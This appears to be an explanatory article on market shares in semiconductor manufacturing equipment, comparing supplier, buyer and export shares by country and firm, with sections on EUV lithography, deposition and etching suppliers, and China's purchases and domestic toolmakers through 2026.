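# Market shares in semiconductor manufacturing equipment by country and firm

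## What a market share counts, and the totals by country and firm

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, into finished computer chips. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel buy these machines from specialist firms. World sales were $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. Five companies received well over half of that revenue: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. China buys more of this equipment than any other country, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict what their firms may sell there.

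Those restrictions have made market shares a policy question, and the published figures can look incompatible. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that American firms earned 44% of world revenue from chip-factory tools in 2019. *Tracing the Import Sources of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Lotze, 2024), a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, puts the United States' share of world equipment exports at 17% in 2023. The two figures are four years apart, but most of the gap arises because the first counts American firms' revenue and the second counts exports from the United States.

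### From wafer to packaged chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, dozens of them in some designs. A factory (a "fab") builds each layer by repeating roughly the same steps on the wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material. A resist-processing machine, or track, coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the track then dissolves the resist that the light hit. An etching tool carves the pattern into the uncovered film. At some steps, an ion implanter replaces the etcher and embeds atoms in the silicon to change how well it conducts. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, and a chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tool flattens the surface for the next film. Process-control tools inspect the wafer along the way.

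All of these machines are wafer fab equipment. Back-end equipment handles the steps after the last layer is done. Dicing tools cut the wafer into separate chips, bonding tools mount each chip on a frame and wire it up, packaging tools seal it in a protective case, and testers check that it works. Khan and colleagues note that a single chip often needs more than 1,000 steps, so this outline omits many of them.

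### What goes into a share

The usual figure in policy papers is the supplier share, which is a ratio of revenues:

*supplier share of a country = equipment revenue of all firms with headquarters there ÷ equipment revenue of all firms in the world*

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, CSET's public database of the chip industry, assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the firm builds its machines.

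If Lam Research, a Californian firm, assembles an etching machine in Malaysia and delivers it to a Korean-owned fab in China, the sale raises the supplier share of the United States, the export share of Malaysia and the buyer share of China. Malaysia gains export share because customs officers record where goods come from, not who owns the seller, and China gains buyer share because the fab is there. A unit share counts the machine as one, whatever its price, while a revenue share weights it by price. The machine also joins China's installed base, the stock of machines already in place, where it may keep working for years after it has dropped out of the annual sales figures.

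Supplier share and buyer share are the easiest measures to confuse, and they can differ greatly. In 2025, fabs in Europe took delivery of $2.9 billion of equipment, or 2% of the world total, and fabs in North America took $10.9 billion, or 8%, according to the regional table from the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ, 2026). The Dutch firm ASML alone earned about a fifth of world equipment revenue that year.

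Some market shares count machines rather than money. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reported for the trade paper DIGITIMES that Chinese-made equipment made up roughly 35% of the tools installed at fabs in China in 2025. This could mean the tools that fabs put in during the year or all the tools in place at its end. Either way, the figure doesn't show the share of money spent, because the most expensive machines in a fab are advanced lithography scanners, which come from abroad.

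### The totals by country

The standard baseline is CSET's for 2019, which Khan and colleagues built from company statements and industry data. It gives supplier shares by headquarters.

| Headquarters | Fab tools, 2019 | Assembly and test tools, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 23% |
| Japan | 29% | 44% |
| Europe | 23% | 6% |
| South Korea | 2% | 9% |
| China | 1% | 9% |
| Taiwan | under 1% | 3% |
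| Other | 1% | 7% |

The right-hand column describes a much smaller business. Khan and colleagues estimate that fab tools contribute 14.9% of the value of the whole chip supply chain, and assembly and test tools 2.4%. Combining the columns with those weights gives rough totals for all equipment in 2019: 41% for the United States, 31% for Japan, 21% for Europe and 2% for China. (The weights measure value added, which is not quite the same as revenue, so the decimals would mean nothing.)

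Newer country totals are harder to find because the Explorer reports equipment shares one type of tool at a time. CSET updated most of its data from 2019 figures to 2024 figures in July 2025, and to 2025 figures a year later. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by CSET's Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, puts China's 2025 share between a low of 0.2% in lithography and a high of 12.6% in CMP. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that Chinese firms supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value in 2023, across all types of tool.

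Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned 37.3% of world wafer fab equipment revenue in 2025, according to figures from the research firm The Information Network published in *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test as Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges* (Castellano, 2026). The total American share must be higher, since it also includes smaller toolmakers. The 37.3% is not evidence of a decline from the 44% of 2019, because it is only a minimum for the American share and comes from a different data firm.

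The same exercise puts China's share of the wafer fab market at a little under 10% at most. ASML, which sells mainly lithography machines, holds 23% of that market, and Chinese firms have almost none of lithography. The estimate assumes that they hold 12.6% of every other category, which is their share of CMP. Their true share is probably well below 10%, because CMP is their best result and only one of many categories.

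### The five largest firms

*Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, by TechInsights, the market research firm whose data CSET uses, puts the world market at $136.2 billion. It ranks ASML first with $27.5 billion, or 20% of the market, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Castellano puts ASML's share at 23.0%.

Castellano's and TechInsights' shares differ almost entirely because they divide by different market totals. Castellano counts only wafer fab equipment, a $116.9 billion market in 2025, while TechInsights also includes test and other back-end equipment. Castellano's 23.0% share for ASML works out to $26.9 billion, very close to TechInsights' revenue figure for the firm. Multiplying his other shares by his market total gives approximate revenues for the other firms.

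| Firm | Headquarters | Financial year ends | Share of wafer fab equipment revenue, 2025 | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | December | 23.0% | $26.9 billion |
| Applied Materials | United States | October | 17.9% | $20.9 billion |
| Lam Research | United States | June | 11.2% | $13.1 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | March | 10.9% | $12.7 billion |
| KLA | United States | June | 8.2% | $9.6 billion |
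| All five | | | 71.2% | $83.2 billion |

The figure in Tokyo Electron's row is Castellano's $83.2 billion total for the five largest firms minus the figures for the other four. The resulting order matches that of TechInsights, which gives the estimate some support. The five firms' $83.2 billion was about 71% of wafer fab equipment revenue in 2025 and 61% of the wider market that TechInsights measures.

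These shares are accurate only to about a percentage point. *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (24/7 Wall St., May 2026) gives growth rates for 2025 from the same research firm: 28.4% for Lam, 17.2% for ASML and minus 1.6% for Applied Materials. Combining each rate with that company's shares for 2024 and 2025 should yield the same world market for 2024, but it yields $112 billion from Lam's numbers, $106 billion from Applied's and $102 billion from ASML's. The growth rates and the shares probably use slightly different definitions of revenue.

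Castellano's forecast for 2026 should be read with more caution. He projects $113.6 billion for the five firms in a market of $143.9 billion, which would raise their combined share to 79%. That requires growth of 36.5% over the year, but by his own figures, Applied Materials grew by 1% in the first half, while Lam, KLA and ASML averaged 16%.

Revenue in a company's annual accounts is usually larger than the revenue in a market-share table. The large toolmakers also earn money from repairs, training and other services, and some sell machines for making displays or inspecting circuit boards. Rankings that use company totals include all of this. The ten largest toolmakers had combined revenue of about $110 billion in 2024, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's Naura climbs up the ranks of the world's chipmaking equipment suppliers*. SEMI counted $117.1 billion of equipment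 sales worldwide that year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94%, which overstates the ten firms' market share, and services probably explain most of the excess. TechInsights does not state in its published ranking whether it counts services. It probably does not, since its ASML figure is very close to Castellano's, which he describes as equipment revenue.

Differences between firms' financial years add a smaller distortion. Tokyo Electron's "fiscal 2025" ended in March 2025, so three-quarters of it fell in 2024, while ASML's 2025 is the calendar year. In a market growing by 13% or 15% a year, a nine-month difference can noticeably change a firm's apparent share.

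### American firms, Asian factories

According to Lotze's figures, Japan and the Netherlands each accounted for 21% of world equipment exports in 2023, Singapore for 18% and the United States for 17%. No Singaporean company is among the leading toolmakers. Companies headquartered in the United States make much of the equipment Singapore exports, since Applied Materials and KLA both have factories there.

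CSIS compared the revenue that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA reported from China, excluding services and products unrelated to chips, with the value of chipmaking machinery exports to China in US trade statistics. The ratio of revenue to exports was 1.1 in 2016, so nearly everything the three firms sold in China had shipped from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 by 2020 and 3.1 by 2024, so no more than about a third of their 2024 sales in China can have come from the United States. The actual fraction is a little lower because the export figure also includes other companies' machines.

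CSIS attributes much of the change to export controls. Early American rules covered only goods that left the United States, and industry sources told CSIS that firms moved shipments abroad to avoid the rules legally. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that the new rule would affect tools made in California, and that KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, gave Nikkei Asia a more ordinary explanation in an article that KrASIA republished in 2026. He said the firms were expanding in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside the United States, and that demand had outgrown Lam's American capacity. Both explanations can be true. The ratio climbed fastest after 2020, when the controls tightened, which supports CSIS's explanation, but equipment demand in China was also booming in those years.

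The pattern continued in 2025. Nikkei's analysis of Chinese customs records shows that direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The three American firms reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in their 2025 financial years, though this includes services, so its ratio to the customs figure is not comparable with the CSIS series. Customs data are the right measure of where the factory jobs are, but they understate China's reliance on American toolmakers several times over.

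### An American toolmaker with a Chinese owner

The headquarters rule has the opposite effect for Mattson Technology, a Silicon Valley company that makes etching, heat-treatment and resist-stripping tools. E-Town Capital, a Beijing investment firm, completed its takeover of Mattson in May 2016, the first successful Chinese purchase of a US maker of chip equipment, according to China Daily's *Mattson* (2020). The Explorer assigns revenue by ultimate parent, so it counts Mattson's as Chinese.

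This matters a great deal for dry stripping tools. CSET, in its July 2025 analysis of the Explorer data, found that China and Japan tied as the top suppliers in 2024, with 35% each, and that Mattson was the leading firm. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, held 7%, so up to 28 of China's 35 percentage points belong to Mattson, which an engineer would call American. In a category this narrow, a single acquisition can look like a national breakthrough. But the whole segment was worth only about $300 million, and Mattson's part at most $84 million, so moving that sum from one country to the other would change each country's total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

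### Is Naura the fifth-largest toolmaker?

In early 2026 several outlets reported a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that placed Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers by 2025 sales, up from eighth in 2022. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) listed ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron ahead of Naura. TechInsights ranks KLA fifth.

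The available revenue figures favour TechInsights. Castellano's share for KLA implies equipment revenue of about $9.6 billion in 2025. Naura took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters, or about $4 billion at KrASIA's exchange rate. The brokers' full-year estimates of 46.8 to 52 billion yuan that China Daily quoted are hard to believe. Naura would have needed almost 20 billion yuan in the last quarter to reach even the lower one, after averaging 9 billion a quarter in the first three.

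TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) relays a growth figure of about 21%, which allows a better estimate. Naura had forecast sales of 27.6 to 31.8 billion yuan for 2024. Growth of 21% would bring that to 33 to 38 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion to $5.6 billion, which fits the nine-month figure. Industry sources told CSIS that about 18% of Naura's revenue came from its battery and solar businesses. Without those, Naura's chip equipment revenue is somewhat over $4 billion, less than half of KLA's. Even the brokers' highest estimate, $7.5 billion, would put Naura about $2 billion below KLA.

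KLA is not among the four firms ranked above Naura, so Global Net most likely left it out of the ranking. This may be because KLA makes inspection and measurement tools rather than machines that process the wafer, though neither news report gives a reason. If KLA were included, Naura would be sixth at best.

### Where the figures come from

CSET's recent supplier shares are based mainly on the TechInsights database. *Semiconductor Market Research Methodology* explains that TechInsights surveys the toolmakers, checks their answers against public information, adds data from buyers and fills the gaps with models. *Semiconductor Chip Market Research Services* adds that major suppliers review and accept the shares. This probably works well for the big listed firms, but there is less to check a small private firm's answers against. CSET warns that the data also lack the location of each sale, so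 they cannot show how much each supplier sells in China. CSET also calls market share a lagging indicator of innovation, because a new tool earns little until fabs have adopted it in volume.

SEMI's billings data add the missing breakdown by region. Members of SEMI and of its Japanese counterpart submit their monthly sales, and SEMI publishes the totals by the region that receives the machines. The series is therefore the usual source for buyer shares, but the published totals do not identify the sellers. SEMI's total for 2025 is within 1% of the TechInsights total, though the two are not fully independent because both start from what toolmakers report about themselves.

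Auditors check company accounts. But besides the problems with services and financial years, some firms don't publish accounts, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company. Customs data include small and private firms, but only cover machines that cross a border, so a tool made and installed in the United States never appears.

Public shipping records are also incomplete because they cover only sea freight. Lotze used them to trace $2 billion of equipment that Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments and TSMC's Arizona subsidiary imported into the United States between 2019 and 2023, and found that 81% came from Japan. The Netherlands, one of the world's two largest exporters of chip equipment, hardly appears in them because ASML sent its lithography machines to Intel by air.

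None of the four sources counts machines that a company builds for its own use, because these are never sold. This hardly matters for most of the industry, but Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, is an exception. It has set up its own equipment subsidiaries and, according to CSIS, makes tools for a secret network of chip factories. A 2022 Huawei patent concerns EUV lithography, the most advanced kind, which only ASML sells. If Huawei built a working EUV machine but didn't sell it, China's supplier share in lithography would stay at 0.2%.

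## Who supplies each type of tool

A chipmaker can't use an etching machine in place of a lithography scanner, so the equipment market consists of dozens of separate markets, some with only one or two sellers. A country with a modest share of total revenue can still dominate the market for a tool that every advanced fab needs.

### Concentration by country and by firm

The Emerging Technology Observatory's Explorer shades these markets by how concentrated they are by country. A market gets the darkest shade if firms from a single country hold more than 75% of it, a medium shade if firms from two or three countries together reach 75%, and no shade otherwise.

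The rule doesn't account for the number of firms. American companies sell 78% of the world's chemical vapour deposition tools, so that market gets the darkest shade. But Applied Materials and Lam Research both make these tools, so a chipmaker unhappy with one can switch to the other, though it can't easily switch to a supplier outside the United States. ASML is the only seller of EUV tools, so chipmakers have no alternative there.

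The result also depends on how finely one divides the market. American firms hold 61% of the market for deposition tools, which gets the medium shade, but their shares of two of its largest segments get the darkest. A dark shade also doesn't prove that a tool is hard to make. Ashley Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guest article for the Observatory, that Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but that these machines are relatively simple and five other countries also make them.

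In the table below, the 2024 figures come from CSET's July 2025 study. The rows marked "older" use Lin's figures. She dates them to around 2021, though the Observatory's change log gives 2019 for most of its data before the 2025 update. China's 2019 shares come from Khan and colleagues, and its 2025 shares from Dohmen and Feldgoise.

| Tool | Year | Main country shares | Leading firms | China's share |
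|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all types | 2024 | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | ASML, Nikon, Canon | 0.2% (2025) |
| EUV scanners | 2025 | Netherlands 100% | ASML | 0% |
| Immersion DUV scanners | older | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% | ASML, Nikon | 0% |
| Dry 193 nm DUV scanners | older | Netherlands 57%, Japan 43% | ASML, Nikon | 0% |
| Resist-processing tracks | older | Japan 96% | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 0.7% (2019) |
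| Dry etching | 2024 | US 59%, Japan 29% | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 11% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | older | Japan 72%, US 16% | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam | under 2% (2019) |
| Deposition, all types | 2024 | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | 7%; 9.8% (2025) |
| Physical vapour deposition | 2024 | US 86% | Applied Materials, Naura | 10% |
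| Chemical vapour deposition | 2024 | US 78% | Applied Materials, Lam | 7% |
| CMP | 2024 | US 60% | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | 12.6% (2025) |
| Wafer bonding and aligning | older | Austria 83%, Germany 13% | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | 4% at most |
| Linear and discrete testers | 2024 | China 69%, US 16% | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST | 69% |

### Why EUV has one supplier

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can gather:

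*smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

Here k is a factor that depends on the photoresist and how the scanner lights the mask. An immersion DUV scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so its ratio of wavelength to aperture is 143 nanometres. The water allows an aperture above 1. An ordinary EUV scanner has an aperture of only 0.33, but its 13.5-nanometre light brings the ratio down to 41 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines, which it calls High NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and a ratio of about 25 nanometres.

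Chipmakers can get finer patterns out of an immersion scanner by exposing the same layer several times, at the price of extra etching and deposition steps. Khan and colleagues, writing in 2021, put the limit of this method at the 7-nanometre generation of chips and considered EUV necessary for mass production at 5 nanometres. (These are names of generations and no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.)

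The short wavelength also makes the machine difficult to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a powerful laser turns tiny droplets of molten tin into a glowing plasma. Khan and colleagues cite a count of 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing in one scanner. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the three leading chipmakers, invested in ASML to help pay for the research. Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV scanner to market. A newcomer would have to repeat all that work to compete for sales of a few dozen machines a year.

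ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. Four of the 48 were High NA machines. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts revenue from the 48 at €11.6 billion, an average of €242 million per machine. *Lithography systems*, from the German technology site heise, lists prices of about €350 million for a High NA machine and €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary EUV machine. If the four High NA machines sold at that price, the other 44 averaged about €232 million, which is above heise's range. That range probably predates ASML's current model, which processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one.

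ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, and its EUV revenue may grow by 45% over the year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). Its order book is nearly full for 2027 and 2028. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for ordinary EUV and immersion DUV machines by about 30% each in 2027, but it now expects this to fall short of demand, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

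Scanners stay in use for decades. ASML estimates in its *Strategic report* that 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 scanners, a model from the early 1990s, still work, and ASML intends to support them until at least 2035. Its installed EUV machines are much newer. ASML added at least 109 of them between the start of 2024 and September 2026, not counting the first half of 2026.

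### DUV by units and by value

ASML also leads in DUV, but it has competitors there. In 2024 it sold 129 immersion scanners, 28 dry 193-nanometre scanners and 152 machines that use 248-nanometre light, according to the data site Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*. It also sold 65 i-line machines, an older type that uses 365-nanometre light. These add up to 374, ASML's own total for DUV, so the company evidently counts i-line as DUV.

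That total fell by a quarter in 2025, to 279, but DUV revenue fell by only about 6%, from €12.8 billion to about €12 billion. The 2025 figure is ASML's system sales of €24.5 billion minus EUV machines and €825 million of inspection and measurement tools. The 2024 figure comes from the same calculation, using the changes that ASML reports for each product. Sales of the cheaper 248-nanometre and i-line machines dropped by €1.1 billion, while immersion sales rose by €0.6 billion. The average DUV machine cost €43 million in 2025, less than a fifth of the price of the average EUV scanner. EUV made up 15% of the lithography machines that ASML sold that year and 49% of its lithography revenue.

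Nikon had 43% of the dry 193-nanometre market in the older data and only 9% of the immersion market. But Khan and colleagues estimate that the immersion market was worth $5.8 billion in 2019 and the dry market $0.78 billion. At those sizes, Nikon's immersion share was worth about $520 million and its dry share about $340 million, and ASML had 87% of the two markets together. Canon makes only 248-nanometre and i-line machines.

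Japan's 17% share of all lithography in 2024 probably overstates what Nikon and Canon sell, because CSET's category seems to include resist-processing tracks. Khan and colleagues counted tracks as lithography in 2019, when tracks made up $2.1 billion of a $14.2 billion market. CSET found that the Dutch share rose by 11 points to 79% between 2019 and 2024, which puts it at about 68% in 2019. Without tracks, ASML's 2019 share would have been at least 73%, so the 68% figure only makes sense if tracks are included. In that case, about half of Japan's lithography share that year would have come from Tokyo Electron and Screen, which sold tracks but no scanners. CSET revised its categories in 2025, but if they still include tracks, ASML's share of scanners alone is higher than 79%.

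China has only 0.2% of the lithography market. If ASML's share in 2025 was still 79%, China's share was worth around €60 million, a quarter of the price of one EUV scanner. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) reached 4% of the market for i-line machines in 2024.

SMEE had planned to introduce an immersion scanner by 2021 or 2022, according to Khan and colleagues. Another state-owned firm in Shanghai, Aishengna, started producing one in July 2026. TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a Chinese industry commentary, reports a target of about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to Chinese chipmakers for production-line trials. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year and describes a Chinese EUV prototype that has yet to make any chips.

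### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, but for some parts of an EUV scanner it has no alternative to its current supplier. Carl Zeiss of Germany makes all of the mirrors, so ASML can't build EUV scanners faster than Zeiss can make mirrors for them. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, mainly to pay for new production capacity, according to an analysis of ASML's accounts on longform.social. The analysis also cites ASML's explanation that EUV components are too unusual for a second supplier to be economic.

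Another German firm, Trumpf, builds the laser that hits the tin droplets. The light source itself comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Under the headquarters rule, Cymer's contribution counts as Dutch even though much of the work happens in California. Gigaphoton of Japan competes with Cymer in DUV light sources.

### Deposition

The three main ways of depositing a film have quite different suppliers. Physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a solid block so that they settle on the wafer, and fabs use it mostly for metals. American firms had 86% of this market in 2024, and Naura had 10%, up from 1% in 2019.

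Chemical vapour deposition forms a film from gases that react on the wafer. China had 7% of the market for these tools, second to the United States but far behind it. Piotech, a Chinese specialist in these tools, gained four percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2024, nearly all of them in the last two years, and Naura gained two.

Advanced chips require atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. Chinese firms had less than 1% of the market for these tools in 2024. Khan and colleagues name ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Kokusai and Lam as the leading suppliers in 2019. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, probably accounts for most of the Netherlands' 11% share of the overall deposition tool market.

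China's largest gain in market share, 13 percentage points, was in deposition tools for products other than integrated circuits, such as tiny mechanical sensors. It is now the largest supplier of those tools. Its 7% share of deposition tools overall in 2024 came partly from these easier markets, so it doesn't measure China's share of the deposition tools that advanced fabs buy.

An older figure, from Lin, gives the United States 90% of rapid thermal processing tools, which heat a wafer for seconds or less. The American share should be lower because her list of American suppliers includes the Chinese-owned Mattson.

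### Etching and cleaning

Chinese firms held 11% of the $18.5 billion market for dry etching tools, which use gases instead of liquids, in 2024. That share was worth about $2 billion. China's two large etching firms, Naura and AMEC, had around 5% each. China gained nine percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while every other country lost share and the United States lost four points. In their home market, Chinese firms supplied 37% of etching tools by value in 2025, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026).

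The American lead in dry etching doesn't extend to every material. In Lin's older figures, Applied Materials and Lam have 84% of the market for tools that etch conductors, but Tokyo Electron has 60% of the market for tools that etch insulating films, and Lam has 36%. TSMC has used AMEC's machines in its 7- and 5-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features. Khan and colleagues found no Chinese capability in atomic layer etching, the most precise kind, in 2019.

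Cleaning relies more on liquids, and here the Japanese firms Screen and Tokyo Electron dominate.

### Smaller front-end markets

Tokyo Electron and Screen sell nearly all of the tracks that work with EUV and immersion scanners, so a fab with ASML's best machines also depends on Japan. Japan is just as strong in the electron-beam machines that write photomasks, which scanners need to print anything. JEOL and NuFlare make 91% of electron-beam lithography tools in Lin's data. The market for electron-beam mask writers was only about $0.5 billion in 2019.

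Applied Materials leads in CMP, where the United States lost seven percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2024 and China gained eight. CSET credits nearly all of China's gain to one firm, Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. China's share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023.

The market for ion implanters was about $1 billion in 2019. The leading suppliers included Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American, and Japan's SMIT. China had under 2% of the market. It lost share over the next five years, then gained 2.8 percentage points in 2025, so its current share must be below 5%.

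KLA is the largest supplier of process control tools, ahead of Applied Materials and the Japanese firms Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec. Most of KLA's $9.6 billion in equipment revenue comes from process control, though it also sells some deposition tools. ASML has a much smaller process control business, which sold 208 inspection and measurement machines in 2025 for €825 million, or about €4 million each. In 2021, Khan and colleagues counted process control among China's chokepoints.

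### Testing and packaging

China's largest share of any tool market is in testers for linear and discrete chips, which are simple components such as amplifiers and single transistors. Its share rose by 24 percentage points in five years to 69% in 2024, while the American share fell by ten points to 16%. But China had only 9% of the market for burn-in testers, which run chips under stress to weed out early failures, and 5% of the market for testers for systems-on-a-chip, the complex processors in phones and computers. Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne are the main suppliers of system-on-a-chip testers.

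In the older figures, firms from Singapore had 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools, and two firms from Austria and Germany had 96% of the market for wafer bonding and aligning tools. Disco of Japan leads in dicing saws.

The United States held 65% of the market for advanced packaging tools in 2024, Japan 15% and China 7%. The American share had risen by 28 percentage points since 2019, the largest gain by any country in any category that CSET tracked. Despite its name, this category covers only the wafer-processing tools, such as etchers, that chipmakers use for packaging. The machines that bond chips together are in a different category, in which China lost share between 2019 and 2024.

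### China's gains from 2019 to 2025

CSET's two studies show that Chinese firms gained steadily in the front end. Their share of deposition tools rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 and 9.8% in 2025. The 2.4-percentage-point gain in 2025 was twice the average annual gain of the previous five years. Their share of etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% to almost 9% and then 10.2% over the same period. Their share of CMP tools has grown more slowly since jumping in 2023, rising about two percentage points in the following two years, and their share of lithography tools hardly changed.

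In back-end tools, by contrast, Dohmen and Feldgoise found that China lost share in all major assembly, testing and packaging categories in 2025. It had gained five percentage points in test tools and four in advanced packaging tools by 2024. Its 69% share of linear and discrete testers may now be lower.

Company accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest the front-end gains have continued. Hsiao (2026) found in the DIGITIMES article *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% over the year. Applied Materials, the leader in both CMP and physical vapour deposition, grew by only 1% in that half-year, according to Castellano's figures. Gross margins at the Chinese firms mostly did not rise with sales, which may mean the firms are winning orders by charging less. If so,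 their share of machines sold is larger than their share of revenue.

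## China's share as a buyer and its reliance on its own toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers sell mainly to fabs in China, so their growth depends on how much equipment those fabs buy and what share of it they buy from Chinese toolmakers. SEMI's billings data measure total purchases fairly precisely. Published estimates of the domestic share range from under 10% to 35%, partly because they measure different things.

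### China's purchases since 2022

| Period | Equipment delivered to China | World total | China's buyer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | $107.6 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | $106.3 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.55 billion | $117.14 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $49.31 billion | $135.06 billion | 37% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $10.99 billion | $36.55 billion | 30% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.91 billion | $40.53 billion | 29% |

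All of these figures are SEMI billings and cover every type of tool. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from SEMI's annual totals, and those for 2024 and 2025 from SEAJ's *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026). A later SEAJ release covers the first quarter of 2026, and *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증* (박, 2026) covers the second quarter.

China's share fell in 2025 because other countries bought more. Its spending fell by only 0.5%, while Taiwan's nearly doubled from $16.6 billion to $31.5 billion. Taiwan's increase accounted for more than 80% of the growth in world sales that year.

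China's share fell to 30% in early 2026, from about 33% in the first half of 2025. The drop looks steeper than that because China did more of its 2025 buying in the second half of the year. Its purchases in the first half of 2026 were about 6% higher than a year earlier, but world sales grew by 19%. World sales then reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). If China bought as much in that quarter as it did a year earlier, about $14.6 billion, its share was again 30%. SEMI (2026) forecast in July that China would remain the largest buyer through 2028, though with slower growth in 2026.

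### Stockpiles or new factories?

Between 2022 and 2024, China's annual purchases of chipmaking equipment rose by $21 billion, while the rest of the world's fell by $12 billion. If the rest of the world had kept buying at its 2022 level, China's share would have reached 38% in 2024 instead of 42%. So about a quarter of the 16-point rise in its share came from the fall in purchases elsewhere.

In the second quarter of 2024, China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose 62% from a year earlier to more than $12 billion, while those of South Korea, Taiwan and North America shrank, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. China's share of global purchases that quarter was 46%, according to Asia Economy's *SEMI "Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY... China Share 46%"*. It had been about 29% a year earlier.

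CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected tighter controls. The United States had greatly expanded its restrictions in October 2022 and said it would update them every year. The toolmakers' statements support this explanation. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon, because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. In August a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

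The other explanation is that China was building a lot of factories for older chips, known as mature-node or legacy chips. SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, credited China's "strong demand and spending power for mature-node technologies" in late 2023, according to Circuits Assembly's *Q3 Semiconductor Equipment Billings Drop 11%, SEMI Reports*. The controls mostly didn't cover equipment for these chips. According to CSIS, foreign chipmakers were wary of investing in legacy chips because they feared Chinese overcapacity, so the tools went largely to China. The trend also began before the 2022 controls. Revenue from China at Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

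These explanations overlap, since a chipmaker can order a machine for a real factory a year before it needs it. But early buying should reduce later orders, and no large drop has appeared. China's purchases were almost flat in 2025 and grew in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings of mid-2024 if most of the earlier buying was stockpiling.

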